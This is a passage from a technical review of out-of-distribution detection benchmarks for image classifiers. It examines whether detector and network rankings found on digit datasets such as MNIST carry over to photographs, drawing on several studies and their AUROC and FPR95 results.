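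Mukhoti and colleagues then kept only images on which the classifiers disagreed moderately, with mutual information between 0.1 and 0.5 for MNIST. Suppose three of the four classifiers in the MNIST ensemble are 90% sure that an image is a 4 and 10% sure that it is a 9, while the other gives 30% to a 4 and 70% to a 9. The mutual information is 0.17, so the image qualifies as near-OOD. But a sloppy 4 could produce the same predictions. Mukhoti and colleagues chose the lower limit to reduce the overlap with real images, which makes such cases rarer but can't rule them out.

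For covariate-shifted images, they reversed the signs of the last two terms and used a network that alters an existing image. Low disagreement between the classifiers is meant to preserve the label, but classifiers can agree on a wrong answer. On the shifted CIFAR-10 images, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 50% to 56%. If the classifiers were overconfident, as they were on shifted ImageNet images, they labelled at most about half correctly. The study reports no shifted digits, so digits and photographs can be compared only on the near-OOD images.

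The table gives the range of AUROCs across several networks, using the entropy of the softmax probabilities as the score. ImageNet-O contains images from outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes that a ResNet-50 classified with high confidence.

| Training set | Networks | Conventional OOD set | AUROC, conventional | AUROC, generated near-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4 convolutional | Fashion-MNIST | 0.989–0.992 | 0.653–0.732 |
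| CIFAR-10 | 6 convolutional | SVHN | 0.867–0.931 | 0.734–0.806 |
| CIFAR-100 | 6 convolutional | SVHN | 0.763–0.845 | 0.511–0.640 |
| ImageNet | 4 vision transformers | ImageNet-O | 0.789–0.924 | 0.770–0.847 |

The generated images are harder in every row, so this failure transfers from digits to photographs. The drop is smaller on photographs, at most 0.09 for every ImageNet network compared with at least 0.26 for every MNIST network, partly because ImageNet-O was already difficult.

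### What "the same order" means

Mukhoti and colleagues also report that models which do well on the generated images do well on conventional tests, and vice versa. They conclude that researchers may not need a separate OOD dataset.

For detectors on ImageNet, the evidence is good. A later version of the study compares five or six detectors on each of six networks, and on every network the detectors ranked in the same order on the generated images as on ImageNet-O. Some of the figures are puzzling, though. With a ResNet-50, the maximum softmax probability reached only 0.582 on OpenImage-O, while the ImageNet-OOD study found an average of 0.846 for 13 convolutional networks.

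For networks on CIFAR-10, the agreement is weaker. If we rank the six convolutional networks by their AUROC with softmax entropy, the rankings on SVHN and on the generated images have a correlation of only 0.2. Adding four vision transformers raises the correlation to 0.74, because all four beat every convolutional network on both sets. The higher figure therefore mostly reflects the gap between the two groups and would not help someone choose among the convolutional networks.

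These experiments do not compare a ranking on digits with a ranking on photographs. Mukhoti and colleagues checked the order separately for each training set, for example by comparing generated digits with Fashion-MNIST. They tested no architecture on both digits and photographs. In the 2022 version, they report only two detector scores for digits, softmax entropy and the maximum softmax probability, which are too closely related to show much about detectors in general.

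The argument that the benchmark predicts real-world performance is also partly circular, because it relies on conventional tests predicting real-world performance, and Mukhoti and colleagues themselves criticise those tests as arbitrary. Researchers could test transfer directly by training one architecture on MNIST and on ImageNet, running the same ten or twenty detectors on both, and correlating the rankings.

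### Why digits look more likely than clothes

Generative models offer a case in which a failure and its mechanism both transferred. Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh (2021), in *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling*, tested a PixelCNN, a network that predicts each pixel from the pixels before it. The density of an image with $D$ pixel values is the product of these predictions:

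$$p_f(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{D} p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

The PixelCNN trained on Fashion-MNIST had an AUROC of 0.074 with MNIST as the OOD set, meaning that a random digit got a higher likelihood than a random item of clothing about 93% of the time. When trained on CIFAR-10, it had an AUROC of 0.113 with SVHN as the OOD set.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to local features, which many kinds of image share and which dominate the likelihood. A dark pixel among other dark pixels is easy to predict, whatever the picture shows. To test this explanation, they built a local model $p_l$ that predicts each pixel using only earlier pixels up to three rows or columns away.

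The table gives the average number of bits per pixel value that each model would need to encode an image, so fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. The last column converts the difference between the models into bits per image. (KMNIST contains handwritten Japanese characters.)

| Training set | Test images | Full model | Local model | Bits per image saved by distant pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Fashion-MNIST (ID) | 2.78 | 2.89 | 86 |
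| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 1.50 | 1.49 | −8 |
| Fashion-MNIST | KMNIST | 2.48 | 2.44 | −31 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 (ID) | 3.12 | 3.25 | 399 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.13 | 2.13 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 3.33 | 3.35 | 61 |

Under the full model, an average digit needs about 1,000 fewer bits than an average item of clothing. Using distant pixels, which carry information about the overall shape, saves only 86 bits on clothing. Any evidence that a digit has the wrong shape is therefore small compared with the bits saved because its pixels are easy to predict.

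To fix this, Zhang and colleagues score each image by the ratio of the full model's density to the local model's, $p_f(x)/p_l(x)$. The last column of the table gives the average logarithm of this ratio, which is highest for the ID images in both halves. With this score, the AUROC rises to 1.000 on MNIST, 0.969 on SVHN and 0.949 on CelebA. The local model has to be limited for this to work, because if it could use every earlier pixel, it would match the full model and the ratio would be 1 for every image.

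The explanation also implies that the failure should disappear when the OOD images are no easier to predict than the ID images. CelebA faces meet this condition because they need slightly more bits than CIFAR-10 photographs. On them, the ordinary likelihood scored 0.602, which is poor but above chance. The failure therefore depends on how easy the OOD images are to predict relative to the ID images, not on whether they show digits.

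### Remedies that changed places

The ranking of the remedies on digits did not carry over to photographs. The table gives the AUROCs that Zhang and colleagues list for six of them. The likelihood ratio divides the model's likelihood by that of a second model trained on randomly altered images. Both complexity scores use the file compressor FLIF to correct for images that are easy to predict, but one uses Glow as its generative model and the other uses PixelCNN. WAIC and MSMA use ensembles of models.

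| Score | Fashion-MNIST vs MNIST | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Full model divided by local model | 1.000 | 0.969 |
| Complexity, Glow | 0.998 | 0.950 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.997 | 0.912 |
| Complexity, PixelCNN | 0.967 | 0.929 |
| WAIC | 0.766 | 1.000 |
| MSMA | 0.693 | 0.991 |

Of the six methods, WAIC and MSMA rank lowest on the grey images and highest on the colour photographs. The rank correlation is −0.43, but unrelated rankings of six methods would give a correlation this low about one time in five, so there is too little evidence to conclude that success on one pair predicts failure on the other. Still, a researcher who had tested only the grey images would have rejected the two methods that did best on CIFAR-10.

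Zhang and colleagues copied most of these figures from the papers that introduced the methods. Those papers used different generative models and training procedures, which may explain some of the changes in order. Applying all six remedies to models trained in the same way would be more convincing. The grey pair also doesn't test a digit classifier, because the ID images are clothes and the OOD images are digits.

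### Rankings among photographs

Detector rankings also change from one set of photographs to another, which limits how well results on digits could predict them. In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) ran four detectors on 16 pairs of datasets, with the same ResNet-34 architecture and training procedure throughout. This avoids the main weakness of the table of remedies. The ID sets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, and the OOD sets did not include MNIST.

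No detector beat any other on all 16 pairs. The Mahalanobis score beat ODIN on 12 pairs with the full training sets, but on only 3 with a tenth of the training images. Tajwar and colleagues attribute the reversal to the Mahalanobis score's covariance matrix, which takes many images to estimate well. The ranking of detectors can therefore change even when the kind of image stays the same.

They also built two small datasets of points in a plane to show that neither confidence nor distance is always the better signal. In the first, the OOD points lie far from both classes and the boundary between them. The classifier is more confident about these points than about the ID points, so the maximum softmax probability has an AUROC of 0, while distance to the nearest training point has an AUROC of 1. In the second, the OOD points lie near the boundary, and a few stray training points lie close to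 them. Here the softmax probability has an AUROC of 1 and the distance has an AUROC of 0.325. A digit benchmark can likewise favour either kind of detector, depending on where its OOD images fall.

The generated benchmark contains a similar reversal on real images. In the 2022 version, softmax entropy beat the Mahalanobis score on SVHN for all four vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10, but lost to it on CIFAR-100 for all four. The ranking of these two detectors can therefore change even between two conventional tests of the same networks.

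The study of coloured digits by Ming and colleagues comes closest to a direct test of transfer, because it used the same five scores on digits, birds and faces. When the scores are ranked by FPR95 for OOD images in familiar settings, the rank correlation is 0.9 between digits and birds, 0.3 between digits and faces, and 0.1 between birds and faces. The digit ranking therefore agreed with each photograph ranking better than the two photograph rankings agreed with each other, but all three correlations are uncertain because they are based on five scores.

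### Blank images and doughnuts

Another way to test whether simple images predict results on photographs is to keep a photograph classifier and simplify only the OOD images. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) did this in *In or Out?*, which also introduced NINCO, a hand-checked set of 5,879 photographs in 64 new classes. They made 17 unit tests, each with 400 synthetic images of one simple kind, such as all black, all white or all grey. A broken or covered camera could produce such images. A detector fails a test if its FPR95 is above 10%.

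Detectors that did well on photographs often failed the unit tests. ViM, the Mahalanobis score and the relative Mahalanobis score each failed several of them on at least 21 of 26 networks. With a pretrained ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, ViM and the Mahalanobis score accepted every black, white and grey image, while the maximum softmax probability rejected them all. CLIP, used without further training, passed most of the unit tests but did worse on NINCO than ordinary ImageNet classifiers.

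A detector can also pass the simple tests and fail badly on a particular new class. The Mahalanobis score with a pretrained vision transformer had the lowest average FPR95 on NINCO and rejected every black, white and grey image, but it accepted 84% of doughnuts, which the network often confused with bagels.

A newer dataset, ICONIC-444 (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026), supports a more favourable answer. It contains over 3.1 million photographs in 444 classes, showing nuts, grains, stones and other small objects falling through an industrial sorting machine, always against the same blue background. Its four tasks use foods as the ID classes, ranging from 7 kinds of almond product to 324 kinds of food. Near-OOD images show other foods, and synthetic OOD images imitate camera faults, corrupted data and transmission errors.

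Krumpl and colleagues tested 22 detectors from the OpenOOD collection. The table gives FPR95 and rank for seven of them, averaged over two architectures and the four tasks. ATS adjusts the softmax temperature for each image using features from the middle of the network, and RankFeat modifies the features before computing a score.

| Detector | Synthetic OOD | Near-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Gram | 0.4% (1st) | 35.7% (1st) |
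| ATS | 13.1% (2nd) | 66.3% (18th) |
| ViM | 14.1% (3rd) | 45.4% (5th) |
| KNN | 20.3% (4th) | 43.8% (2nd) |
| Maximum logit | 54.2% (15th) | 59.1% (9th) |
| Maximum softmax | 62.4% (20th) | 68.8% (19th) |
| RankFeat | 93.8% (22nd) | 92.4% (22nd) |

Across all 22 detectors, the rank correlation between results on synthetic images and results on near-OOD images is 0.80. Without ATS it would be 0.95. The synthetic results predicted the ranks of most detectors well but the rank of ATS very poorly, and nobody could have identified that exception from the synthetic results alone. They were also a poor guide to how well a detector would work. The Gram score accepted almost no synthetic images but more than a third of the unfamiliar foods.

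Two differences between the studies may explain why they reach different answers. Krumpl and colleagues average over 25 kinds of synthetic image, so one complete failure has limited effect, whereas Bitterwolf and colleagues count each failure separately. ICONIC-444's photographs are also much more uniform than ImageNet's. In both studies, the classifier learned from photographs and only the OOD images were artificial. A digit benchmark also simplifies the training images, so neither study shows how well detector rankings on digits would transfer to photographs.

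### Five possible causes of poor transfer

The evidence is strongest where scores are saturated. The four MNIST networks in the generated benchmark had AUROCs within 0.0033 of each other on Fashion-MNIST, but differed by up to 0.079 on the generated digits. VGG-11 led ResNet-18 by only 0.0004 on Fashion-MNIST, about the size of the reported spread between runs, and fell behind it on the generated digits. A harder OOD set fixes saturation. But saturation can't explain WAIC's change of rank, because a score of 0.766 on the grey images is far from the ceiling.

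The small number of classes may also matter. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have images of the same size and similar content but 10 and 100 classes. When each served as the OOD set for the other, the Mahalanobis score beat softmax entropy on all six convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, but on only three of the six trained on CIFAR-100. CIFAR-100 also has a tenth as many training images per class, so the number of classes may not be the cause of this difference. The ranking of the networks was more stable, with a correlation of 0.77 between the generated near-OOD sets for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Adding EMNIST's letters to a digit classifier's training set a few at a time would increase the number of classes without changing the image format.

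Simple pixel statistics caused the same likelihood failure on grey images and on photographs, which helped that finding transfer. But uniform images may favour particular detectors. Krumpl and colleagues found that scores based on features generally did best on ICONIC-444, whereas methods that alter the features, such as ASH, do better on ImageNet. They attribute this to the low variation within each class of controlled photographs, which gives the features a more regular structure. Digits also vary little and have plain backgrounds, so they may favour the same scores. The Gram score fits this pattern, since it did best on both coloured digits and ICONIC-444, but it also did best on birds, whose backgrounds vary much more.

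There is hardly any evidence on whether using independent factors in digit images limits how well detector results predict results on photographs. A program can choose a digit, its colour and its position independently, but in photographs the object, background and lighting tend to be correlated. Ming and colleagues varied the strength of one such correlation and found that it affected how well the energy score worked. But they compared all five scores at only one strength per dataset, so we don't know whether the correlation changes the scores' ranking. Repeating their comparison at each strength would answer this and take few resources.

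Pretraining affects which detector performs better. Digit classifiers are usually small networks trained from scratch, while many photograph classifiers are pretrained on a much larger collection. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the Mahalanobis score beat softmax entropy for all six convolutional networks trained from scratch but did worse for all four pretrained transformers. Those networks differed in architecture as well as pretraining, but Bitterwolf and colleagues compared ConvNeXt with and without pretraining on ImageNet-21K. In their unit test of single-colour images, the Mahalanobis score accepted every image without pretraining and 2.8% with it. The softmax score accepted none in either case, so pretraining reduced the gap between the two detectors from 100 percentage points to 2.8.

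The kind of pretraining matters too. Networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K generally did best on NINCO, while several pretrained on other large collections were among the most accurate classifiers but surprisingly poor at detection. Krumpl and colleagues warn that pretrained networks may have an unfair advantage on OOD classes they have already seen. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked for this by comparing the NINCO classes that overlap with ImageNet-21K to those that don't, and found no substantial difference in how much pretraining helped.
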